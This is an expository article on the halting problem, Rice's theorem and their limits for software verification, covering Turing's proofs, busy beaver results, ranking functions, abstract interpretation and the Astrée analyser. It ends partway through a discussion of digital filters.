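# The Halting Problem and Software Designed to Be Verified

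## What the halting problem and Rice's theorem prove

The halting problem is the problem of determining whether a given computer program eventually stops on a given input. No algorithm does this correctly in every case. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician H. G. Rice published in 1953, extends this result to almost any question about what a program computes. Both belong to computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems step-by-step procedures can solve.

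The two theorems are also used to argue that nobody can verify any system that matters. The argument is that no procedure can verify software in general, and that operating systems, compilers and flight controllers are software. *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) notes that teachers of programming and software engineering often invoke the halting problem to justify the programmers' folklore that no program can determine for every other program whether it will terminate. E. G. Daylight, a historian of computing, recalls people throwing the words "impossible", "undecidable" and "halting problem" at him when he was a doctoral student in the early 2000s. Some researchers have since applied the argument to artificial intelligence. It is true that no procedure can verify software in general, but whether the conclusion follows depends on exactly what the theorems rule out, and particularly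 on the word "every".

### Programs, machines and verifiers

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a clerk could follow without ingenuity. A program is an algorithm written in a language that a computer can execute, and its input is the data it starts from. Proving that no algorithm can do a certain job requires a more precise definition of an algorithm, and *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) gave the one that mathematicians still use.

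Turing modeled his machine on a person calculating on paper. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol determine what it does next, which can include writing or erasing a symbol, moving one square left or right, and changing state. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever.

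A table of such rules is text. Turing showed how to write any table in a few letters and then convert the letters to digits, which turns his four-state example into a 47-digit number. Once a program is a number (or a text file), it can be the input of another program. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine and computes the same sequence as that machine. A laptop running downloaded software does much the same. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the halting result does not depend on the tape and holds for essentially any notion of computation.

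A specification is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do, such as "returns the input list in ascending order" or "never sends the password file over the network". A verifier is a procedure that takes a program and a specification and tries to show that the program meets the specification. A question is decidable if a single algorithm always stops with the correct yes-or-no answer, whatever the input.

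### The halting proof

Suppose that somebody has written a decider for the halting problem. Call it HALTS. It takes a program p and an input x, it always stops, and it returns "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if p runs forever. With HALTS as a subroutine, anyone can write the following program, whose input is the text of a program:

```
program Q(p):
    if HALTS(p, p) = yes:
        loop forever
    else:
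        stop
```

Q passes p to HALTS twice, once as the program and once as that program's input. A program can take its own text as input. For example, a word-counting program can count the words in its own source code. Q then does the opposite of what HALTS predicts p will do on its own text.

When Q runs on its own text, it calls HALTS(Q, Q), which by assumption always returns "yes" or "no". If it returns "yes", Q loops forever, so the answer was wrong. If it returns "no", Q halts at once, so the answer was wrong again. The rest of Q is a few lines that any beginner could write, so HALTS cannot exist.

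The computer scientist Christopher Strachey shortened this proof to a few lines in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. His routine takes no input, and its only step is to jump back to the start if the decider predicts that the routine will terminate. Strachey (1965) wrote that he had never seen a proof in print, and that he had promptly forgotten the details of one Turing once gave him in a railway carriage. He concluded that the function which tells terminating programs from the others "cannot exist". A reader, H. G. ApSimon, objected that it does exist. Daylight, who retells the exchange, rightly sides with ApSimon. Every such program either terminates when run or does not, so each has a correct answer, known or unknown. Undecidability means that no single program can compute all of these answers.

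The argument also works on any real software proposed as a halting decider. The Q built from that software is a specific program on which the software returns a wrong answer or none, and each candidate fails on its own Q.

Confirming that a program halts is easy, since one can run it and wait. Hamkins and Nenu add that one can also recognise a program stuck in a repeating loop, because it eventually returns to an earlier configuration. The hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating a configuration. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of a program that searches for twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13) and prints one more digit each time it finds a pair. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there are not, the program will eventually print its last digit and then keep testing larger numbers without ever repeating a configuration.

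### What Turing proved in 1936

Hamkins and Nenu show that Turing's paper does not contain the halting theorem, although textbooks usually credit the theorem to it. They collect eleven statements that do so. The word "halt" does not occur in the paper. Turing wanted machines that write out the digits of a real number, so for his purposes a good machine never stops. He called a machine "circle-free" if it prints infinitely many digits and "circular" if it prints only finitely many. His first undecidability result is that no machine can correctly classify every machine as one or the other.

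Turing's proof differs from the modern one. He supposed that a sorting machine existed and used it to build a machine H, which tests the numbers 1, 2, 3 and onwards in turn to see whether each describes a circle-free machine. When H finds the first such machine, it writes the first digit of that machine's output. When it finds the second, it writes the second digit of that one's output, and so on. Each stage takes finitely many steps, so H is itself circle-free. Eventually H reaches its own number. The sorter cannot classify H as circular, because H is circle-free. But if the sorter classifies it as circle-free, H has to compute a digit of its own output by first computing that same digit, so it never gets any further. Neither classification is possible, so the sorting machine cannot exist. Turing knew of a shorter argument but avoided it because it might leave readers feeling that "there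 must be something wrong".

From this, Turing proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol. He used this second result to answer the *Entscheidungsproblem*, the question of whether some procedure can determine if any given formula of first-order logic is provable.

The modern statement of the halting problem came later. Lucas traces it to Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, which has machines that "eventually stop", and traces the name to Martin Davis's 1958 book. Hartley Rogers used the phrase in print in 1957, but he had Davis's manuscript. Lucas concludes that the halting problem is not among Turing's contributions. Hamkins and Nenu, however, think it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" the theorem, because the printing problem and the halting problem translate into each other so easily. If a program is changed to print a special symbol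 just before it stops, a method for the printing problem can determine whether it halts. Conversely, a program can be changed to stop exactly when it prints the symbol, so that a method for the halting problem can determine whether the symbol is ever printed.

The papers disagree about credit, but both accept that the two problems are equally hard. For software, the printing problem may even be the more natural of the two, because "Will this program ever output that?" is very close to what a security reviewer wants to know.

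### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns semantic properties of programs, which depend only on the function a program computes. Two programs that compute the same function either both have a given semantic property or both lack it. "Returns the square of its input" is semantic. "Contains a loop" and "is longer than a hundred lines" are syntactic, because they describe the program's text and can be checked by reading it. A semantic property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

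A partial computable function is one that some program computes, where the program may run forever on some inputs and so give no value for them. If a set S contains some but not all of these functions, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide, from the text of an arbitrary program, whether the function that program computes belongs to S.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, studied sets of numbers that a program can list one after another and proved that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". In ordinary words, he explained, no general method can extract any information about the set from the program that lists it. He then added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Rice thus recognized that the lack of a general method does not rule out methods for important systems, and he thought this too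 obvious to need more than a sentence.

Some facts about a running program are not semantic in this sense. One program can halt within five steps while another takes longer to compute the same function, so Rice's theorem does not apply to whether a program halts within five steps. Anyone can decide that question by running the program for five steps.

The proof is a reduction: one shows that a decider for the property would yield a decider for halting. A security example makes it concrete. Count whatever a program sends over the network as part of its output, and let the property be "sends the secret key to an outside address". Suppose that somebody has a tool, LEAKS, which always stops and always answers correctly whether a program does this. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new program:

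```
program W:
    run P on x, discarding anything P prints or sends
    send the secret key to an outside address
```

W leaks the key if and only if P halts on x. If P halts, W reaches its last line, which leaks the key. If P runs forever, W never reaches that line, and nothing leaks because W discards anything P tries to send. A program can write W by pasting P into a template. Given W's text, LEAKS would determine whether P halts on x without anyone running W. Since P and x were arbitrary, LEAKS would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

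The same argument works for any non-trivial semantic property, not only those involving keys or networks. Suppose first that a program that runs forever and outputs nothing lacks the property. Because the property is non-trivial, some other program B has it. We can build a wrapper that runs P on x with its output suppressed and then behaves exactly like B. If P halts on x, the wrapper computes what B computes and so has the property. Otherwise, it computes what the idle program computes and lacks the property. A decider for the property would therefore again decide halting. If the idle program does have the property, the same argument applies to the opposite property, since a method that decides one decides both.

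Excluding programs that run forever does not remove the difficulty. Rice proved the corresponding result for functions that give a value on every input, and observed that it does not help to restrict these further to the primitive recursive functions, which programs with only bounded loops can compute. The properties in question concern the whole set of values that a function takes over infinitely many inputs, and knowing that every run will end is not enough to determine what that set contains.

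### What a verifier has to give up

Ideally, a verifier would be sound (it never accepts a program that violates the specification), complete (it accepts every program that meets the specification), and guaranteed to terminate with an answer. No verifier can meet all three requirements if it has to handle all programs and the specification is a non-trivial semantic property. A sound and complete verifier accepts exactly the programs that have the property, so if it also always terminated, it would decide the property, which Rice's theorem rules out.

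A checker for the specification "never sends the secret key" can always terminate if it gives up either completeness or soundness. A checker that rejects any program whose text contains a network instruction always terminates, and it is sound provided that programs have no other way to send data and cannot rewrite themselves. It is not complete, because it rejects a web browser that never sends the key, and a program whose only network instruction is on a line that never runs. A test harness that runs each program for a thousand steps and accepts it if it hasn't sent the key is complete and always terminates, but it is unsound because it accepts a program that first sends the key at step 1,001.

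Giving up termination works for some specifications but not all. If the requirement is that a program halt on a certain input, a verifier can run the program on that input and accept when it halts. That verifier is sound and complete, but it never returns a result for programs that run forever. No such verifier exists for "never sends the secret key". Suppose a verifier accepted exactly the programs that never leak the key, and was allowed to run forever on the rest. One could run it on W while also running W itself and watching for a leak. Eventually either the verifier would accept or W would send the key, so the two runs together would decide whether W leaks. The reduction has already shown that this is impossible.

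Rice proved the general form as a corollary. If a program that produces nothing has some non-trivial property, then no procedure can list all the programs with that property. Most safety requirements are of this kind, since they forbid something and a program that does nothing satisfies them. However long it runs, a verifier that handles all programs must either accept some that violate such a requirement, or reject or stay undecided on some that satisfy it.

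### Real computers have finite memory

A common objection is that Turing's machines have unlimited tape and no real computer does. The objection is mathematically correct. A machine with n bits of memory, including registers and anything else that can change, has at most 2ⁿ different states. If it runs without outside input, each state determines the next. If it hasn't halted after 2ⁿ steps, it has been through 2ⁿ + 1 states, counting the first, so at least one state has occurred twice and the machine will repeat itself forever. We can therefore decide whether it halts by simulating it for 2ⁿ steps. The simulator has to be larger than the machine it checks, since it needs n bits for a copy of the memory and about n more for the step counter. A program like the twin-prime search cannot run forever without repeating on such a machine, because its numbers eventually outgrow the memory.

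So halting is decidable for every physical computer, but a simulation of up to 2ⁿ steps is impractical even for small n. With n = 100 bits, about enough memory to store a twelve-letter word, 2ⁿ is roughly 1.27 × 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, the simulation could take about 40 trillion years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. Each additional bit doubles that time. A laptop with eight gigabytes of memory has some 69 billion bits, and its number of possible states has about 20 billion decimal digits.

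Gregory Chaitin argues in *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics* that the halting question is easy with a deadline, because you can find out whether a program halts within a year by running it for a year. The difficulty arises only when there is no time limit, which he concedes is a matter of pure mathematics and not the real world. But running the program gives an answer only when the program halts or the deadline passes, and only for one input. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and anyone installing it in an aircraft wants to know before take-off whether it halts on all of them.

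Finite memory thus makes the problem solvable in principle, but a method that visits states one at a time needs too much computation to be practical, except on components with very little state. A controller whose entire changeable memory fits into 30 bits has about a billion states, and an ordinary computer can visit them all in minutes.

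## Why a single chosen program can still be proved correct

By the halting theorem, no single algorithm answers correctly for every program. People often take it to mean something stronger, that some programs are beyond every algorithm. The two claims differ in the order of "for every" and "there is":

- The theorem establishes that there is no algorithm A such that, for every program P, A answers correctly about P.
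- It does not establish that there is a program P such that, for every algorithm A, A fails on P.

The halting problem is never undecidable for a single program with a fixed input. The program either halts or runs forever, so either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" correctly answers whether it halts. Finding out which algorithm is right requires a proof or watching the program stop, and whether a proof exists depends on the program.

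Even when a program is written to defeat a halting decider, it can be easy to prove whether that program halts. Suppose a decider answers "no" for every program. The program Q built to defeat it runs the decider on Q's own code, gets "no", and halts at once. The decider is wrong about Q, but anyone can prove in one line that Q halts.

*Proving Program Termination*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, disputes the popular belief that undecidability makes termination proofs hopeless. It changes the problem slightly, so that a tool may return "unknown" but must never give a wrong answer. Automatic termination provers work this way. A person with one particular program in mind can often prove that it terminates without such a tool.

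### Euclid's algorithm

Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, neither of them negative and at least one of them above zero:

```
program GCD(a, b):
    while b ≠ 0:
        replace (a, b) by (b, remainder of a divided by b)
    return a
```

Given 1,989 and 867, the program goes through the pairs (1989, 867), (867, 255), (255, 102), (102, 51) and (51, 0), and returns 51.

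To prove that the loop always ends, we need a ranking function, a quantity that decreases on every pass and cannot decrease forever. Here b is a ranking function. Each pass replaces b with a remainder after division by b, which is at least 0 and less than b, so b decreases. In the example, b takes the values 867, 255, 102, 51, 0. A nonnegative whole number can decrease only finitely many times, so the loop ends.

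The same idea gives a bound on the running time. Let r be the remainder after one pass. The next value of b is r, and the one after that is the remainder of b divided by r. If r is at most half of b, this new remainder is less than r and so less than half of b. If r is more than half of b, then r goes into b once and leaves b − r, which is also less than half of b. So b falls to less than half its value every two passes. If b starts below 2⁶⁴, it is below 1 after at most 128 passes, and the loop stops. This bound holds for every pair of 64-bit inputs, even though there are too many pairs to test.

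A program that returns 7 on every input halts, so a proof of correctness must also show that the answer is right. This part of the proof uses an invariant, a fact that is true every time the loop begins a pass. Here the invariant is that the current pair has the same common divisors as the original inputs. The remainder equals a minus some multiple of b, so any number that divides both a and b also divides the remainder, and any number that divides both b and the remainder also divides a. Each pass therefore leaves the common divisors unchanged. When the loop stops, the pair is (g, 0). Every number divides 0, so the greatest common divisor of that pair is g, which the program returns.

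By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide which programs compute the greatest common divisor, because doing so is a non-trivial semantic property. This does not conflict with the proof above, which relies on facts about remainders and would be useless for most other programs.

### Turing's proof of 1949

Turing himself proved a routine correct, thirteen years after *On Computable Numbers*. Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8* records his paper "Checking a large routine", which he gave in Cambridge on 24 June 1949 at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC, an early computer. His example was a routine that computes the factorial n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, doing each multiplication by repeated addition. Wiedijk explains in *A large routine* that Turing presented the program as a flow chart, used invariants to show that its result is right, and used a variant (also called a ranking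 function) to show that it stops.

The routine has one loop inside another. The outer loop counts up with a variable r and keeps r! in a variable u. To get from r! to (r + 1)!, the inner loop adds the old value of u to u r times. For example, when r = 3, u is 6, and adding three more sixes gives 24, which is 4!. In *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, Filliâtre rewrote the routine for Why3, a program-verification tool. His invariant for the outer loop is that r lies between 0 and n and that u equals r!. His variant, or ranking function, is n − r. When r reaches n, the variant is zero and the invariant gives u = n!, the required result. The inner loop also needs a variant, and the number of additions left can be used.

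Wiedijk considers the ideas in Turing's 1949 paper the main concepts behind the best approach to program verification known today. Tony Hoare developed a logic for this approach in 1969. The printed version of Turing's paper contained several transcription errors, and a corrected text appeared only in 1984. Readers of the 1949 printing had to find the errors themselves, which is a weakness of any proof that only people check.

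### Listing proofs and checking them

Both of these proofs took some insight. A mechanical search can also find a proof wherever one exists, although it is too slow to be practical. The search uses a theory, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference in which one can write statements about programs. The theory is assumed to be sound, meaning that everything it proves about programs is true. A formal proof is a finite text in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A computer can therefore check whether a text is a proof. To verify a program, it generates all texts in order of length, discards those that are not proofs, and accepts the program when it finds a proof whose last line is "this program meets its specification".

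This verifier takes any program and never accepts a bad one, but it searches forever on some correct programs. Rice's corollary implies that no procedure can list exactly the programs that never send the secret key. Proof search in any sound theory lists only such programs, so it must miss some, and those have no proof in that theory. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, the extended text of a conference talk, uses the same reasoning to derive a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. If a sound theory proved either "halts" or "does not halt" for every program, we could solve the halting problem by listing its proofs.

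*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* also shows that there is no computable limit on proof length after which a search can stop and conclude that there is no proof. Every program that halts has a proof that it halts, because a complete record of its run is one. There are finitely many halting programs of each size n, so some length g(n) is enough for the shortest proofs of all of them. If anyone could compute g(n), they could list every proof up to that length and conclude that any program of size n without a proof of halting on the list runs forever. That would decide halting, so g is not computable. An engineer who has searched for a year without success has therefore learned very little about whether a proof exists.

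Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Suppose a program comes with a text that is meant to prove it correct. A checker tests whether each line of the text is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and whether the last line states that this program is correct. The text is finite, so the checker always stops, and its answer is always right. Whether a given text proves a given program correct is therefore decidable. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because the question is about two texts and not about the function that the program computes.

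A builder can refuse to run any program without an accepted proof that it meets its specification. If the theory is sound, every program that passes is correct, no matter who or what wrote the proof. This rule also excludes some correct programs, but that is a loss only if the builder needs one of them and cannot find a provable program that does the same job.

### Short programs that nobody has settled

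Some very short programs have resisted every attempt at proof. The best-known is the Collatz loop:

```
program COLLATZ(n):
    while n > 1:
        if n is even: replace n by n / 2
        else: replace n by 3n + 1
```

The Collatz loop halves n when n is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 when n is odd, and stops when n reaches 1. Starting from 7, n goes through 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1. The obvious ranking function is n itself, but it fails because n rises from 7 to 22 at the first step. Nobody has found a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever, and as of 2026 nobody knows whether the loop ends from every starting number. Running the loop settles the question for only one starting number at a time, and only if the loop ends from that number.

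Collatz is a single well-chosen puzzle, so it doesn't show how common such programs are. The busy beaver problem is more systematic. According to Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits*, the mathematician Tibor Radó was dissatisfied with Turing's self-referential proof and imagined sorting Turing machines into finite groups by their number of rules. For machines with n states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of them takes before halting. No algorithm computes S(n) for every n. If one did, we could run any n-state machine for S(n) steps, and if it was still running, we would know that it never halts.

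But any single value of S may have a proof. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) shows that the fifth is 47,176,870. The rules of a five-state machine can be written in about 16.7 trillion ways. The team cut these to 181,385,789 by filling in a rule only when a run first needs it and by skipping machines that differ only in the names of their states. They then proved whether each remaining machine halts in Coq, a proof assistant that checks each step of a formal proof. A contributor known as mxdys released the complete Coq proof in spring 2024.

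The halting machines were easy to handle because a modern computer runs 47 million steps quickly. To prove that a machine runs forever, the team usually looked for a set of configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one, and is closed, meaning that no step leads out of it. A machine that starts inside such a set can never halt. Since no universal algorithm exists, the team wrote many algorithms that find such sets for large families of machines. The remaining thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them falls into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

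Allen Brady, who proved the four-state value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. He was wrong, and I take that as a warning against declaring a particular program hopeless because clever people have failed with it.

With six states the work has run into something like Collatz. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives a short program that halts if and only if a certain six-state machine, called Antihydra, does:

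```
program ANTIHYDRA:
    h = 8, c = 0
    while c ≠ −1:
        if h is even: add 2 to c
        else: subtract 1 from c
        add half of h, rounded down, to h
```

The program takes no input. The values of h begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and the loop stops if odd values ever outnumber even ones by more than two to one. Researchers have simulated 2³⁸ passes of the loop, about 275 billion, by which time c was above 2³⁷. If odd and even values came up at random like heads and tails, the chance of c ever falling to −1 after that would be below 10 to the power of minus 28 billion. Almost everyone who has looked at Antihydra therefore expects it to run forever. But a fixed rule determines each value from the last, and nobody has proved that this rule prevents such an excess of odd values.

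Antihydra turned up in a search through small machines. Nobody designed it to be hard, so difficulty of this kind can arise by accident, though it seems to be rare among small machines. Blanchard and colleagues put the number of six-state machines to examine at about 33 billion. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 1,303 (608 if equivalent machines count once) as still undecided on 30 October 2026, or about one in 25 million. This rate is not a reliable estimate for real software, because most small machines, unlike most useful programs, do something trivial.

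### Programs that set theory cannot settle

Antihydra may yet have a proof. For some other programs we know that the usual axioms of mathematics contain none, provided that those axioms are sound. The axioms in question are those of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, and the program is a version of the proof search described above:

```
program SEARCH:
    for each text, in order of length:
        if the text is a ZF proof that 0 = 1: stop
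```

SEARCH halts if and only if ZF contains a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so it cannot prove that SEARCH runs forever. If ZF is also sound, it cannot prove the false statement that SEARCH halts.

Researchers have been competing to write this kind of program as a Turing machine with as few states as possible. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published a machine with 7,910 states, and Stefan O'Rear reduced the number to 748 within the month. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists four new records in October 2026. The smallest known machine has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov published it on 21 October, with a formal proof in Rocq (formerly Coq).

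Aaronson explains what this means for the busy beaver function in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. Anyone who had proved the value of S(215) would know how long to run the 215-state machine before concluding that it never halts, and so could settle whether ZF is consistent. ZF therefore cannot prove that value or any later one. The five-state proof can be carried out in ZF, so the first value that ZF cannot prove is somewhere between S(6) and S(215). Aaronson has conjectured that it is S(20) or earlier.

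If we add "ZF is consistent" to ZF as an axiom, the larger theory proves in a few lines that SEARCH runs forever. That proof relies on the new axiom, so we should trust it only as far as we have reason to believe that ZF is consistent. The larger theory also cannot settle whether its own version of SEARCH runs forever. For every program that runs forever, some sound theory proves that it does, but no single sound theory whose axioms a computer can list proves this for all such programs.

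*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* uses an earlier machine of this kind, comparable in size to a Python program of one or two hundred lines, as part of its argument that programs are "fundamentally and essentially at odds with full understanding, proof and correctness". The evidence does not support so broad a claim. The machine shows that a short program can be unprovable, but O'Rear designed it that way, so it is weak evidence about programs that people write for others to understand.

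### What the builder's choice buys

Two programs can compute the same function and differ completely in whether anyone can prove them correct. Take Euclid's algorithm and add a pointless test:

```
program GCD2(a, b):
    if one of the first a + b texts is a ZF proof that 0 = 1: return 0
    else: return GCD(a, b)
```

If ZF is consistent, the test never succeeds, and GCD2 always returns the greatest common divisor, just as GCD does. If the test did succeed, GCD2 would return 0, which is never the greatest common divisor of the numbers that GCD accepts. A ZF proof that GCD2 is correct would therefore also show that the test never succeeds, for any a and b. That would prove in ZF that ZF is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So GCD2 has no correctness proof in ZF, although GCD has one that fits on half a page.

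Rice's theorem is about the functions that programs compute, and GCD and GCD2 compute the same one. The builder chooses the program text, so a builder who wants greatest common divisors can write GCD. Nobody would seriously write GCD2, but a programmer could easily write a loop whose exit depends on an unproved arithmetical fact, as the Collatz loop's does. Such a loop is usually easy to repair. If the Collatz loop also stops after 10,000 passes, then 10,000 minus the number of passes so far is a ranking function, and the proof that the loop halts takes one line. The programmer then has to decide what the program should do when it reaches the limit, and the specification has to allow for it.

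The choice helps much less when someone must judge programs that other people have already written. A virus scanner cannot have a suspicious file rewritten, and if it must give a correct yes or no about every file, it faces the original problem. Builders are not guaranteed success either. There is no computable limit on how long the search for a proof may take, and for some functions, no program that computes them has a proof of halting in the chosen theory. But a builder who cannot find a proof for one program can write a different program for the same job.

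## Analysers that reject what they cannot prove safe

No verifier for all programs can be sound, complete and certain to terminate, so engineers have to choose which property to give up. When a bad program could crash an aircraft or an operating system, they usually give up completeness and accept a tool that rejects some correct programs. How usable the tool is depends on which correct programs it rejects and how hard they are to rewrite.

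Most of these tools are based on abstract interpretation, a theory that Cousot and Cousot introduced in *Abstract interpretation* (1977). An abstract interpreter runs a program on sets of possible values, such as "anything from 0 to 99", rather than single values. One abstract run covers every real run, along with some that can never happen.

### Running a loop on ranges

The following program adds up a table of 100 numbers, stored in cells 0 to 99:

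```
program SUM(table):
    i = 0, total = 0
    while i < 100:
        total = total + table[i]
        i = i + 1
    return total
```

Suppose the specification is that the program never reads outside the table. The analyser tracks the range of values i can have at the top of the loop. When the program first reaches the loop, the range is 0 to 0. After one pass it is 0 to 1, after two passes 0 to 2, and so on. For this loop the range stops growing at 0 to 100, after a hundred passes. In a loop with no fixed limit, the range could grow forever, and then the analyser would never halt.

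Widening prevents this. If one end of the range has moved since the last visit, the analyser pushes that end out to infinity at once:

| Visit | i at the top of the loop | i inside the loop | i after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to ∞ (widened from 0 to 1) | 0 to 99 | 1 to 100 |
| 3 | 0 to ∞ (no change) | 0 to 99 | 1 to 100 |

The third visit changes nothing, so the analyser stops. It has found a range that contains the starting value and that no pass through the loop can leave, much like the closed sets the busy beaver team used to show that machines run forever. Inside the loop, i lies between 0 and 99, so every read falls within the table. Widening makes the range larger than necessary, but one more pass without it recovers some of the lost precision. That pass shows that i at the top of the loop is either the starting 0 or a value from 1 to 100,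 so the loop can exit only when i equals 100.

Now let the program read the table backwards:

```
program SUM2(table):
    i = 0, j = 99, total = 0
    while i < 100:
        total = total + table[j]
        i = i + 1
        j = j - 1
    return total
```

SUM2 is as safe as SUM. At the top of every pass, i + j equals 99, so j stays between 0 and 99 as long as i does. But the analyser keeps a separate range for each variable and records nothing about their sum. The range of j goes from 99 to 99, then 98 to 99, and widening then sets the lower end to minus infinity. The loop tests only i, so the test never raises that lower end again. The analyser reports that table[j] may read before the start of the table. Engineers call such a report an alarm, and this one is a false alarm. Removing the widening would not help, because the range of i always allows one more pass, and the lower end of j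 would keep falling by one forever.

A more elaborate analyser could track sums and differences of pairs of variables. It would accept SUM2 but need more time and memory, since a program with a thousand variables has about half a million pairs. A simpler fix is to delete j from SUM2 and read table[99 − i]. The index 99 − i is between 0 and 99 whenever i is, so the original analyser no longer raises an alarm.

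### Searching for proofs that loops end

A program that reads cell 0 of its table forever never reads outside the table, so the range analysis accepts it. To show that a loop ends, a tool needs a ranking function. Termination provers look for one by fixing its general shape and solving for the details. Take this loop on whole numbers:

```
while x < y:
    x = x + 1
```

The prover can search all quantities of the form r = ax + by + c, where a, b and c are constants to be chosen. Each pass raises x by 1 and so changes r by a. For r to fall by at least 1, a must be −1 or less. r must also be at least zero whenever the loop runs, which is whenever y is at least x + 1. Since x and y can be any size, positive or negative, b must equal −a. The values a = −1, b = 1 and c = 0 meet both conditions and give the ranking function y − x. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities,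 can automate this search for loops with linear tests and updates.

Some loops end but have no ranking function of this shape:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if the next input is 0: x = x − 1
    else: x = the next input, y = y − 1
```

On the first branch r changes by −a, so a must be at least 1. The second branch can set x to any number, so r could rise when a is positive, and no choice of constants works. A prover can instead try a pair of quantities and compare pairs the way a dictionary orders words. The pair (y, x) falls on both branches, because the first lowers x and leaves y unchanged, and the second lowers y whatever happens to x. If none of the forms the prover can try fits, it returns "unknown", as Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko allow.

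For functions that call themselves, Chin Soon Lee, Neil Jones and Amir Ben-Amram proposed another test in 2001, the size-change principle. A program terminates if every endless chain of calls would make some value fall infinitely often without ever rising, and the value is of a kind that cannot do so, such as a nonnegative whole number. The Ackermann function is a good example:

```
function A(m, n):
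    if m = 0: return n + 1
    if n = 0: return A(m − 1, 1)
    return A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))
```

Two of the three calls in this text pass m − 1, and the third passes m unchanged with n − 1. In an endless chain of calls, either m would decrease infinitely often, or from some point on only the third call would occur and n would decrease every time. Neither can happen, so A halts on every input, even though the value of A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits.

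To automate this, a tool draws a small diagram for each call, recording only which arguments it passes on no larger than before and which it makes strictly smaller. The tool combines the diagrams of consecutive calls until no new ones appear. It then checks that some argument gets smaller in every diagram that leads from a function back to itself and does not change when combined with itself. There are only finitely many possible diagrams, so the test always ends with a yes or a no. This does not contradict the halting theorem, because a program can fail the test and still halt. For example, a function that counts i up to n by calling itself with i + 1 fails because no argument gets smaller, even though y − x was an easy ranking function for the same kind of loop.

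The test is decidable but can be slow. A function with five arguments has 3²⁵ (about 847 billion) possible diagrams for a call to itself, though real programs usually produce very few of them. Lee, Jones and Ben-Amram proved that the decision problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it can be solved using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the program, and is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved within such a limit. No polynomial-time algorithm for it is known.

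### Code written for the analyser

Programmers can avoid most of this difficulty by restricting how they write code. Holzmann (2006), in *The Power of 10*, proposed ten rules for safety-critical C code at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He chose rules that a tool can check and kept the list short so that developers might follow it. The three most relevant rules here ban recursion (and goto), require a fixed upper bound on every loop, and forbid memory allocation after start-up.

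Holzmann calls the ban on recursion "perhaps the biggest surprise". Without recursion no function can end up calling itself, so a tool can list every chain of calls and add up the stack memory that the longest chain needs. Because loops have fixed bounds, the tool can also calculate a limit on the running time by multiplying the bounds of nested loops. A program that allocates all its memory at the start cannot run out halfway through a flight. The loop rule suits a sound analyser because it requires that a tool be able to prove the bound. A loop that always ends still breaks the rule if the tool cannot prove its bound. These rules make some code less convenient to write. Code that walks a linked list needs an extra counter, and code that would naturally explore a tree by recursion has to manage its own fixed-size stack.

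Aircraft makers had been writing flight-control code under similar restrictions. Mauborgne, in *ASTRÉE*, describes critical software as having restrictive production rules and very few bugs, which makes it nearly ideal for a sound analyser. He writes that work on Astrée, an analyser for such code, began informally in December 2001, and that it was first tried on 10,000 lines of avionics software. The developers wanted to test Patrick Cousot's claim that specialising an abstract interpreter to one class of programs can make it more precise and more efficient.

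Astrée checks for run-time errors: division by zero, arithmetic overflow, reads outside an array and other operations whose result C leaves undefined. It does not check whether the software flies the aircraft well. On a 132,000-line Airbus program, the analyser the team started with raised about 1,200 false alarms. An engineer has to investigate every alarm to find out whether it is false.

Digital filters are one source of such alarms. A filter smooths a signal by mixing each new input with its own last two outputs, for example

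y = 1.5 y₁ − 0.7 y₂ + u

where u is between −1 and 1. Starting from zero, y never exceeds 10 in size. But suppose an analyser has only the range −M to M for both y₁ and y₂. It computes that y can be as large as 1.5M + 0.7M + 1, which is more than M for every M. The range grows on each pass, widening sends it to infinity, and the analyser raises an overflow alarm. The extreme values behind that calculation (y₁ = M together with y₂ = −M) never keep occurring in a real run. Astrée's developers therefore added a description made for filters, an ellipse that contains all possible pairs (y₁, y₂) and that no step of the filter leaves.

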